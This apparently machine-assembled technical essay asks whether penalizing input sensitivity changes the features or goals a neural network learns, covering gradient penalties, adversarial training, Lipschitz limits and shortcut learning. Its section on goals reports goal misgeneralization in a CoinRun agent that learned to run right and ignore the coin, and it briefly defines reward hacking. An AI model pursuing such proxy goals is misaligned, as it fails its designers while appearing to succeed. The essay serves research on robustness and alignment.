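# Does penalizing input sensitivity change what goals or features a network learns?

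## What is input sensitivity, and what would count as a change in what a network learns?

The input sensitivity of a neural network is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. A highly sensitive image classifier may change its answer when a few pixels are altered in a way no person would notice. Some training methods penalize this sensitivity, which can make networks more robust to both random noise and deliberate tampering. It is harder to tell whether these methods also change what a network learns. A penalized network might make decisions in the same way but respond less sharply to changes in its input, or it might learn to rely on different properties of the data or, if it chooses actions, learn a different goal.

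### The slope of a network

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, passes them through layers of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear operations, and outputs another list, which for a classifier contains one score per category. The loss on a labelled example is a number that is large when the scores are wrong and near zero when they are right. Standard training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible.

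Take a toy classifier of bird photographs with only two inputs. The first, x1, measures how much the bird looks like a waterbird. The second, x2, measures how much the background looks like water. Both run from −1 to 1, and the score is

s = 3·x1 + 4·x2,

where a positive score means "waterbird" and a negative one "landbird". If x1 rises by 0.1, the score rises by 0.3; if x2 rises by 0.1, it rises by 0.4. The list of these rates, (3, 4), is the input gradient. A second output, say −x1 − 2·x2, would have its own input gradient, (−1, −2), and the two lists stacked as rows make up the Jacobian, J. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, use it to approximate what a small perturbation ε does to the output:

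f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + J(x)·ε,

with an error of the order of ε squared. The larger the entries of J, the less stable the output.

A norm measures the size of a gradient as a single number. The l1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, which gives 7 for the toy classifier. The l2 norm is ordinary length and gives 5. The l-infinity norm takes the largest absolute value, 4. The choice matters because a norm also determines what counts as a small change to the input. Suppose changes are limited to 0.1. If the limit applies to each input separately (an l-infinity limit), both can change at once and the score shifts by up to 0.7. If it applies to the l2 length of the whole change, the score shifts by at most 0.5. If it applies to the sum of the absolute changes (an l1 limit), the largest possible shift is 0.4, which comes from changing only the input that affects the score more.

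The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change anywhere in the input space, for a stated norm. For the toy classifier and the l2 norm it is 5, and since the function is linear, the slope is 5 everywhere. Real networks are nonlinear, so their slope varies. If the output were the larger of s and zero, the input gradient would be zero wherever s is negative, but the Lipschitz constant would still be 5 because the slope is 5 where s is positive. So a network can be nearly flat at every training example and still have a large Lipschitz constant, because it is steep in regions with no data.

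The literature uses "gradient penalty" for penalties on the gradient with respect to either the inputs, as above, or the weights. At the input (0.5, −0.2), the toy score has the input gradient (3, 4), which equals the weights, and the weight gradient (0.5, −0.2), which equals the input. The input gradient describes how the score changes when the photograph changes and the network stays fixed. Ordinary training already uses the weight gradient of the loss, which describes how the loss changes when the weights change and the photographs stay fixed, to choose its steps. Penalizing the size of that gradient favours places where the loss is flat in the weights, and it need not make the network any less sensitive to pixels. An input-gradient penalty is also easily confused with a penalty on the size of the weights themselves. Hoffman and colleagues point out that for a linear model, penalizing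 the squared entries of the Jacobian is the same as penalizing the squared weights. The two penalties differ in a nonlinear network.

### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

The toy classifier is modeled on a real dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The bird is a core feature, meaning that it determines the label under every distribution of interest. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst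 of the four combinations of bird and background. It had classified every training image correctly, including those 56, so the training loss did not reveal this weakness.

A shortcut is a decision rule based on a spurious feature, so it works in training but fails when the feature no longer correlates with the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are smaller, are always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore sort the pictures perfectly: by shape, by number of white pixels, and by position. A simple network learned the position rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Testing it on more pictures from the same source could not have revealed this,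 because all three rules sort those pictures correctly too. People expect the network to use shape, but nothing in the data marks shape as the intended rule. Only pictures that the rules classify differently can show whether the network uses it.

Formal definitions are still unsettled, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes defining a spurious feature as one that carries information about the label in training that the core feature lacks, and carries none in deployment. Read strictly, this definition excludes Waterbirds, because the bird's species fixes the label, so the background adds no information once the bird is identified, in training or afterwards. Networks still rely on the background, so the looser definition is more useful here.

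### Three things a penalty could do

Suppose a penalty shrinks the toy classifier's input gradient. The score might become 1.5·x1 + 2·x2, which halves every slope but leaves every photograph in the same category.

The score might instead become 3·x1 + x2, which keeps the same two features but weights them differently, and this changes some decisions. A waterbird on land with x1 = 0.8 and x2 = −0.9 scored −1.2 under the original rule, which is wrong, and scores 1.5 under the new rule, which is right. But the penalty could equally have produced x1 + 3·x2, which still gets this bird wrong. Both new rules have an input gradient of l2 length 3.16, down from 5, so their total sensitivity is the same. They differ in reliance, meaning how much the output changes when one feature alone changes. Reliance on the background falls from 4 to 1 under the first rule and from 4 to 3 under the second. The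 second rule reduces reliance on the bird by more, from 3 to 1, so the background now counts for three times as much as the bird.

The last possibility is that the features themselves change. A real network receives pixels, so its earlier layers have to compute anything like x1 and x2. Under a penalty, those layers might stop computing a measure of the background or start computing a measure of plumage.

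Accuracy on ordinary test data does not show which of these three outcomes occurred. Hoffman and colleagues cut the size of a handwritten-digit classifier's Jacobian from 32.9 to 1.1 while test accuracy went from 98.9% to 99.0%, and any of the three could produce those figures.

### Tests of reliance

The simplest test is to count errors on examples that break the correlation, such as waterbirds on land. A high error rate could mean that the background outweighs the bird, or that the network never learned to recognise birds well. To distinguish these explanations, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, pasted the test birds onto plain grey. For a network with standard training on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with the backgrounds in place and 93.7% on grey. For a network trained without any counterexamples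 to the correlation, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. The networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so some of their ability to recognise birds may come from that training.

Another approach changes only one region of the image. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, pasted objects onto backgrounds taken from other pictures, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions have the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the gap in accuracy between them measures reliance on the background's class. For ImageNet-trained networks, the gap was 6 to 14 percentage points. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) covers either the object or its surroundings with random noise and compares how much each harms performance. This revealed trends that had been missed by saliency maps, which mark the pixels that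 seem to matter most to a decision. Researchers often draw these maps from input gradients, so gradients alone may not show what a network relies on.

Cue-conflict images contain two features that indicate different answers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, ResNet-50, a widely used image network, chose the shape 22.1% of the time, while people chose it 95.9% of the time. For some years this was the standard evidence that image networks depend on texture.

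*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that a forced choice measures preference rather than reliance. A network can favor a cue because it is more conspicuous, and the 2018 pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture, but only 28% (people kept 76%) when they cut the picture into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. Shuffling also creates edges that no training photograph contained, which may explain part of the drop. Still, the same architecture looks texture-driven on one test and shape-driven on the other, so a claim that a penalty "increases reliance on shape" means little without the name of the test.

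### What a network represents and what it uses

The last layer of a typical classifier multiplies each feature from the earlier layers by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko and colleagues removed this layer, froze the earlier ones, and trained a new last layer on a small set of images in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Frozen layers cannot learn new features, so the original network must already have represented the information about the bird but made too little use of it.

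*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) notes that retraining only the last layer changes how much a feature contributes to the output but leaves it just as easy to decode, so the network still encodes the background. *Complexity Matters* (2024) attributes the improvement from retraining to a large drop in the weight on spurious neurons relative to core ones.

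Last-layer retraining can therefore be used to measure what features a network has learned, as well as to correct how it uses them. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used it to compare training methods, and found the features from standard training highly competitive with those from methods designed to resist spurious correlations. Much of the difference between such methods is probably in how the last layer weights the features.

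Last-layer retraining has limits as a test of what a network has learned. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no gain when the retraining data had the same imbalance as the training data, so a fair comparison of a penalized network with an unpenalized one needs the same balanced set for both. Networks also don't always learn a core feature that retraining can recover. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on images with an easy handwritten digit on top and a harder picture below. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks' accuracy on the worst group was 0%. Retraining recovered the lower picture well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for a simple network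 that the spurious feature competes with the core one and eventually suppresses it.

With those cautions, two measurements are enough to separate the three effects of a penalty, at least in principle:

| What the penalty changed | Accuracy where the correlation breaks | The same, after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes only | Same | Same |
| Weights on existing features | Different | Same |
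| The features themselves | Usually different | Different |

Real networks are messier, since middle layers can reweight features too.

### What "goal" can mean

For a network that acts, the corresponding question is whether its goal changes. In reinforcement learning, a network called the agent receives observations and chooses actions, and training adjusts it to collect more of a numerical reward. If the same behaviour served two objectives throughout training but later serves only one of them, that one is the agent's goal. "Goal" in this sense need not refer to anything inside the agent.

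In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the 100,000 generated training levels, but they then tested the agent with the coin in random places. The agent still competently reached the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. Its behavioural objective was to move right, although the intended objective was to get the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

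When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a blind policy of moving and jumping to the right. The agent's score alone would have hidden the failure, because it might pass for partial success.

Formally, Langosco and colleagues require that the agent's path look more like the pursuit of some reward than like the output of an unoptimized device, and that the agent's reward be low. They don't specify how low, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. In CoinRun, the reward correctly reflected what the designers wanted, but the agent scored badly on it. This differs from reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a flawed proxy reward but does badly on what the designers want.

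Small changes to the training data had a large effect. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the theoretical point that if situations that distinguish the two goals are rare enough, an agent with the wrong goal still earns close to the optimal average reward, so training does little to correct the goal. But no single fraction of counterexamples is enough for every task. Waterbirds has 5% counterexamples, and networks trained on it still fail on them.

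"Move right" and "go to the end wall" also coincided in training, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time. Yet the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different proxy for the coin than the policy, which chooses actions. Maps of the critic's input gradient highlighted the wall and occasionally the coin, so it was unclear whether the coin affected the critic's output. Over 950 images, the critic's average output did not discernibly differ with and without a coin in view.

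## How is input sensitivity penalized?

Most sensitivity penalties add a term to the loss. Other methods perturb the training inputs or restrict the weights. For small perturbations, several of these methods are nearly the same penalty, measured in different norms.

### Penalizing the gradient directly

The oldest method is double backpropagation, which Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced in papers of 1991 and 1992. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute gradients: it starts from the loss and works backwards through the layers, applying the chain rule at each one. Drucker and LeCun carried it all the way back to the input, which gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value, and added the squared length of that gradient to the loss:

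L(x, y) + λ·‖∂L/∂x‖²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty added to the loss. Training on this sum requires differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights, which takes a second backward pass. According to Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, Drucker and LeCun had to work out these derivatives by hand and kept to small networks. Software now computes them automatically. Varga and colleagues say the idea has been independently rediscovered several times, including by them.

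Most of the researchers who rediscovered the method wanted robustness, but Varga and colleagues wanted to improve ordinary accuracy. With only 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, double backpropagation raised test accuracy from 55.6% to 57.5%, and a penalty on the slopes of the scores raised it to 59.2%. With the full training set, the gains were at most half a percentage point.

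The gradient of the loss is a single vector. Hoffman and colleagues instead penalize the whole Jacobian of the scores, using its squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squares of all its entries. The toy bird classifier with two outputs has the rows (3, 4) and (−1, −2), so its squared norm is 9 + 16 + 1 + 4 = 30. An exact calculation needs one backward pass per output, or 1,000 for ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues avoid this by drawing a random direction v of length 1 in the space of outputs and computing the gradient of the single number v·f(x). With C outputs,

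‖J‖² = C · (average of ‖v·J‖² over all directions v).

In the toy case, v = (1, 0) gives 2 × 25 = 50 and v = (0, 1) gives 2 × 5 = 10, while the average over all directions is 30. A single draw can be far off, but the errors largely cancel within a batch of examples. With batches of 100 images and one draw per image, the trained networks were nearly identical to those from the exact method. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on handwritten digits and at most twice as long on the larger networks they measured. (One of the paper's formulas omits the factor C, though its algorithm includes it. The omission only rescales λ.)

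### Noise and attacks

Adding random noise to the training inputs has a similar effect. Suppose the loss is the squared error, and training adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input value. Expanding f around x shows that the average loss is approximately

(f(x) − y)² + σ²·‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²·(f(x) − y)·(sum of the second derivatives of f).

The middle term is a gradient penalty of strength σ². The last term is a problem because it has no lower bound. In *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) showed that, for training, the extra terms reduce to a single non-negative term that involves only first derivatives. This is because the best-fitting function equals the average label at each input, so the errors f(x) − y cancel out. The remaining term is a Tikhonov regularizer, one of a classical family of penalties on the size of a function's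 derivatives. The equivalence holds only for small noise, since the expansion drops higher powers of σ.

Random noise mostly moves an input in directions that have little effect on the network's output. If the score is linear with gradient g, noise with standard deviation σ per input value typically shifts it by about σ·‖g‖. In d dimensions, the noise vector has a length of about σ·√d, and a perturbation of that length along g shifts the score by σ·√d·‖g‖. A 224 by 224 pixel color image has 150,528 input values, so the perturbation along g shifts the score about 388 times as much as random noise of the same length.

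Adversarial training aims its perturbations. It adjusts the weights to minimize the average over training examples of

max L(x + δ, y), over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The usual way to search for the maximum is projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the input a short step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls it back if it has left the permitted region, and repeats. PGD-3 takes three such steps. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), explains that because the search can miss the worst perturbation, training minimizes only a lower bound on the worst-case loss and gives no guarantee about that loss.

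For small ε, the maximum has a simple formula. Write g for the gradient of the loss at x. To first order,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ,

so the attacker wants the permitted δ with the largest g·δ. As with the toy classifier's score, the largest gain depends on the norm that limits δ: it is ε times the l1 norm of g under an l-infinity limit, ε times the l2 norm under an l2 limit, and ε times the l-infinity norm under an l1 limit. In general, a limit in the lp norm leads to a penalty in the lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This lq norm is the dual of the lp norm. To first order, then, adversarial training minimizes

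L(x) + ε·‖g‖q.

The last column of the table shows this for the toy classifier's waterbird on land, which has a score s of −1.2. The usual logistic loss for a waterbird is ln(1 + e^(−s)), and its gradient at this input is (−2.31, −3.07).

| Norm that limits the attack | Worst perturbation | Norm of the loss gradient penalized | Added loss at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | Every input moves by ε | l1 | 0.54 |
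| l2 | Along the gradient | l2 | 0.38 |
| l1 | Only the steepest input moves | l-infinity | 0.31 |

The first of these attacks raises the loss from 1.46 to 2.04, an increase of 0.58, so the formula slightly underestimates the increase. The shortfall grows with ε because the formula ignores curvature. A gradient penalty measures the slope at the training example, while a multi-step attack searches the region around it.

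Training against small attacks may not require a search for adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) instead penalizes sensitivity along the few input directions to which the network is most sensitive, recomputing them at every training step. In a 784-dimensional input space, seven such directions accounted for about two thirds of the effect of adversarial perturbations, while seven random directions accounted for almost none. Training took as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, but multi-step adversarial training did substantially better against large perturbations.

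### A test on ImageNet

If the first-order formula is a good guide, an l1 penalty on the loss gradient at ordinary images should protect against l-infinity attacks almost as well as adversarial training. Earlier attempts on large datasets had fallen well short. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came much closer. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, to minimize

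0.8·L(x, y) + 1.2·(ε/σ)·‖∂L/∂x‖₁

on unperturbed ImageNet photographs. Here ε is 4/255, or four brightness levels out of 255, and σ = 0.225 is the constant by which they divide pixel values before the network receives them. All the networks started from the same kind of standard pretrained model. To measure robustness they used AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

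| Training | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial (PGD-3) | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

The gradient penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the computing time. It needs five passes through the network per batch, compared with eight for adversarial training with PGD-3 and two for standard training. The gap in robust accuracy narrows to 0.42 points for the weakest attack, as expected of a first-order approximation. However, the adversarially trained network may be at a disadvantage there because it trained only against the strongest of the three attacks. With a 100-step PGD attack, the gap stayed below 10 points up to ε = 32/255. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy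 to 52.48% but cut accuracy on unperturbed images to about 76%. All these robust accuracies are upper limits, since a stronger attack might cause more errors.

The two methods produced different functions. The adversarially trained network usually had large loss gradients on images it misclassified, while the gradient-penalized network often had small ones. In both networks, however, the gradients concentrated on the edges in the picture.

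Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace the earlier failures mainly to ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, which are smooth functions of a similar shape, and trained each version separately with the gradient penalty and with adversarial training. Under the gradient penalty, robust accuracy was 6.8% with ReLU, 30.0% with GELU and 30.6% with SiLU. Accuracy on unperturbed images was also much lower with ReLU, at 16.9% compared with 60.3% for GELU. The choice of function made little difference under adversarial training, where robust accuracy was 31.6% with ReLU, 32.6% with GELU and 33.4% with SiLU.

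A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions, so the slopes of its scores are constant within a region and jump at the border. Training adjusts each weight using the derivative of the penalty with respect to that weight, which contains no information about the jumps. Varga and colleagues had already noticed the problem, but it caused them no visible trouble on handwritten digits and small photographs. It probably becomes serious only at the penalty strengths needed for robustness on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also needed a very low initial learning rate and an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, so ReLU may not explain all the earlier failures. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) uses GELU because its objective penalizes second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network.

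### Limits on the Lipschitz constant

A gradient penalty is a pressure on slopes at the training examples. A limit on the Lipschitz constant holds everywhere. The usual way to impose one relies on the fact that the stretching of successive layers multiplies at most: if one layer can double the distance between two inputs and the next can triple it, together they can increase it at most sixfold. In symbols,

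Lip(F) ≤ Lip(f1) × Lip(f2) × … × Lip(fK).

For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the Lipschitz constant in the l2 norm is the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so a ReLU network is 1-Lipschitz if all its matrices have a spectral norm of at most 1.

Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the limit. Parseval networks add a penalty to the loss for each layer,

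(β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖²,

which is zero when W preserves all lengths. Because this term competes with the rest of the loss, the limit holds only approximately. Spectral normalization divides W by an estimate of its spectral norm. Other designs build W from unrestricted numbers in a way that always preserves length, for example as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, or choose each training step so that W never loses the property.

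If a network has a known Lipschitz constant L and its top score exceeds the runner-up by a margin M, no perturbation with an l2 length below M/(√2·L) can change its prediction. The factor √2 accounts for the top score falling while the runner-up rises. A wrong prediction with a large margin is also guaranteed to be stable.

Such networks used to be small and inaccurate. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained one with two billion parameters that classified 57.0% of ImageNet test images correctly. For 41.2% of the images, the classification was both correct and guaranteed not to change under perturbations of l2 length up to 36/255, or 0.14. A version trained for perturbations of length 1 reached 41.0% and 22.4%. These figures aren't comparable to the 51.58% for the gradient penalty, which was measured only against known attacks and with a limit of 4/255 per input value, equivalent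 to a total l2 length of up to about 6.1.

Layer-wise penalties apply the same reasoning without a hard limit. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, adds up

φ′(z_i)²·‖W_i‖²

over the units in each layer and averages over the layers, where W_i holds the weights into unit i and φ′(z_i) is the slope of its nonlinearity. The sum is the squared Frobenius norm of that layer's own Jacobian, so it needs no backward pass to the input. In 960 training runs with small networks on eight datasets, average accuracy was 76.70% with this penalty, 76.36% with a penalty on the input gradient of the loss, and 76.27% with neither. Martnishn concludes that layer-wise methods stand apart from the rest. That holds on the noisy datasets, but overall dropout, which switches off random units during training, came second at 76.55%, ahead of spectral normalization at 76.43%. The differences between the new penalty and either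 of those were not statistically significant.

Transformers are harder to limit. Their central operation, attention, multiplies each part of the input by other parts, so the slope grows without bound as the input grows and no Lipschitz constant exists. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews remedies, including replacing these products with a scaled cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their lengths. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues rescaled attention, replaced the usual sum of a layer's input and output with a weighted average, and constrained the weight matrices after every training step. A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy at predicting Shakespeare's text. On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 reached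 21.2% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10^264 and four times as much training text.

The low accuracy at a bound of 10 may not apply to smooth transformers in general. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) proved in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* that one family of transformers with a built-in Lipschitz limit can approximate any function in a class that obeys the limit. If that result carries over to designs like Newhouse's, the low accuracy must come from the network's size or its training, or predicting internet text must require a steeper function.

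### Where the penalty falls

A classifier converts its raw scores, or logits, into probabilities, and the loss depends on the probabilities. A penalty can act on the input sensitivity of the logits, the probabilities or the loss, with quite different results. The toy classifier's logit has a slope of 5 everywhere. The table gives the l2 slopes for three photographs of waterbirds.

| Photograph | Logit | Slope of logit | Slope of probability | Slope of loss |
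|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical bird over water (0.8, 0.9) | 6.0 | 5 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Typical bird over land (0.8, −0.9) | −1.2 | 5 | 0.89 | 3.84 |
| Atypical bird over land (−0.8, −0.9) | −6.0 | 5 | 0.012 | 4.99 |

Varga and colleagues prove the general rule behind the last column, which is that the gradient of the loss equals the transposed Jacobian of the logits times the difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label. A loss penalty therefore acts mostly on examples that the network gets wrong and fades as the fit improves. In their experiments, this made λ harder to tune. A network can also sometimes shrink the penalty by becoming steeper. Doubling both weights of the toy classifier doubles every logit slope, but it cuts the loss gradient for the first photograph from 0.012 to 0.00006 because the classifier becomes even more confident.

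A network can satisfy a limit on the sensitivity of its logits alone without changing any of its decisions. As Newhouse and colleagues recall from earlier work, dividing the logits of any classifier by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz and leaves every decision the same. The guaranteed radius doesn't change either, because the margin shrinks in proportion. The limit affects decisions only when combined with a loss that rewards large margins.

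Penalizing the slope only at the training examples might produce a staircase, flat at every example and steep in between. Varga and colleagues tested this by fitting a network to 100 noisy points from the curve sin(5x) with such a penalty. The fitted curve became smoother everywhere, and with the best λ its mean squared error fell to a tenth of the unpenalized value. Very large values of λ flattened it too much. The network was capable of representing a staircase, because it fitted the flat steps when they gave every point a twin 0.001 away with the same y value. Something about the training process must therefore have kept it from finding that solution. This is good evidence for one dimension, where 100 points leave only narrow gaps, but it may not carry over to photographs, which are much sparser in their input space.

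The Frobenius penalty averages sensitivity over training examples and directions, whereas a Lipschitz constant depends only on the most sensitive input and direction. The computed bound can be far above the true constant. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in Newhouse's network with the bound of 10^264 was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained baseline, so the network was far from the worst case its bound allows.

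### Ordinary training already limits sensitivity

A network without a sensitivity penalty still faces some pressure to be smooth. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, study a quantity they call geometric complexity, the average over the training set of the squared Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian:

(1/n)·Σ ‖J(x)‖².

Hoffman and colleagues penalize geometric complexity, but here it serves as a measurement. Networks with standard random starting weights compute something close to the zero function, so their geometric complexity starts near zero, and nearer still with more layers. It then grows as the network fits the data. When Dherin and colleagues trained a network on ten points from a parabola, the learned curve seemed to stay about as short as its training error allowed.

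They also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 until the training loss was zero. Larger learning rates and smaller batches gave lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy. Penalties on the size of the weights and random errors in the training labels also lowered geometric complexity. Such effects can be large. In Hoffman's handwritten-digit networks, an ordinary weight penalty reduced the norm of the Jacobian from 32.9 to 4.6, and dropout reduced it to 21.5.

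The proposed explanation for the learning-rate effect starts from the fact that training moves in steps of finite size. To a close approximation, gradient descent with step size h minimizes

L + (h/4)·‖∂L/∂θ‖²,

where θ stands for the weights, so it contains a weight-gradient penalty that nobody added. Under some conditions this pressure passes to the input gradient. The first layer shows how. It computes W·x + b; let u be the gradient of a logit with respect to that result. The gradient with respect to W and b has the squared length ‖u‖²·(1 + ‖x‖²), and the input gradient is Wᵀu, whose length is at most the spectral norm of W times ‖u‖. A small weight gradient therefore implies a small input gradient, provided that the spectral norm of W has not grown to compensate. Dherin and colleagues prove a version of this that combines all the layers.

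The proviso matters because training can increase the spectral norms. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) still describes the transfer from weight gradients to input gradients as theoretically unclear. The experiments are limited to digits and small photographs. The built-in pressure toward small input gradients is also weak compared with an explicit penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the l1 norm of the loss gradient over 10,000 ImageNet images. It averaged 3,892 for a Swin Transformer with standard training and 37 for an adversarially trained one of the same design.

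## When does a penalty change the solution and not only its steepness?

Scaling down all of a classifier's scores by the same factor makes it less steep without changing its decisions, so a limit on steepness alone does not rule out any set of decisions. The limit starts to affect the solution when the loss requires scores of a certain size, because the network must then reach that size with a limited slope, which is easier with some features than with others.

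### What a 1-Lipschitz classifier can represent

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that Lipschitz limits don't make classifiers less expressive, contrary to common belief. The limits do make regression models less expressive, because the size of the output matters in regression. Classification depends only on the ranking of the scores, which rescaling preserves.

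They also construct a 1-Lipschitz classifier directly from the decisions. For any boundary between two classes, let f(x) be the distance from x to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving the input by r changes its distance to the boundary by at most r, so this signed distance function is 1-Lipschitz however jagged the boundary is. For the toy bird classifier, f is the original score divided by that classifier's Lipschitz constant, 5. The waterbird on land, which scored −1.2, now scores −0.24, and the smallest change that would correct the decision has l2 length 0.24.

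Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce a nearly fractal boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake. They also trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with all the labels replaced by random ones. The networks fitted at least 99.8% of the training images. With one of the losses, 91% of the training images were both fitted and guaranteed to keep their label under perturbations of l2 length up to 36/255. The same network was right on only 1% of new images, which is chance, so a network can be provably smooth around its training examples without having learned anything useful.

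### The loss sets the scale

A 1-Lipschitz network whose training ignores margins gives guarantees that are correct but close to zero, as Brau and colleagues point out. In practice the limit therefore comes with a loss that rewards large scores for the right class. One is the hinge loss, max(0, m − y·f(x)), where the label y is +1 or −1 and m is the required margin. Another is the logistic loss with a temperature τ,

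ln(1 + e^(−τ·y·f(x))).

Since τ multiplies the score, training a 1-Lipschitz network at temperature τ is the same as training a τ-Lipschitz network with the ordinary loss. The usual setting of τ = 1 therefore limits how steep the classifier can be, and Béthune and colleagues blame this setting for much of the poor reputation of Lipschitz networks.

An unconstrained network can avoid the choice by growing steeper. Its logistic loss approaches zero only as its Lipschitz constant goes to infinity. In a network that Béthune and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, the largest spectral norm of any layer grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data. This growth changed little besides the network's steepness, and accuracy stayed at about 99%.

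With the Lipschitz constant fixed, the temperature τ affects the classifier's decisions. At high τ, the loss is nearly zero for examples that are safely on the right side of the boundary, so training concentrates on the rest and accuracy is high. As τ approaches zero, the logistic curve becomes a straight line, and minimizing the loss amounts to maximizing the average of y·f(x). Every example then has equal influence on training, including those already far from the boundary. Béthune and colleagues call this average the mean certifiable robustness, and they prove that the classifier that maximizes it can be barely more accurate than a coin flip, even when the classes do not overlap.

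In a toy example with two classes, each class had a large cluster with 90% of its examples and a small one with 10%. Low temperatures led the network to treat the small clusters as noise. Rare counterexamples to a spurious correlation, such as waterbirds on land, are small clusters like these.

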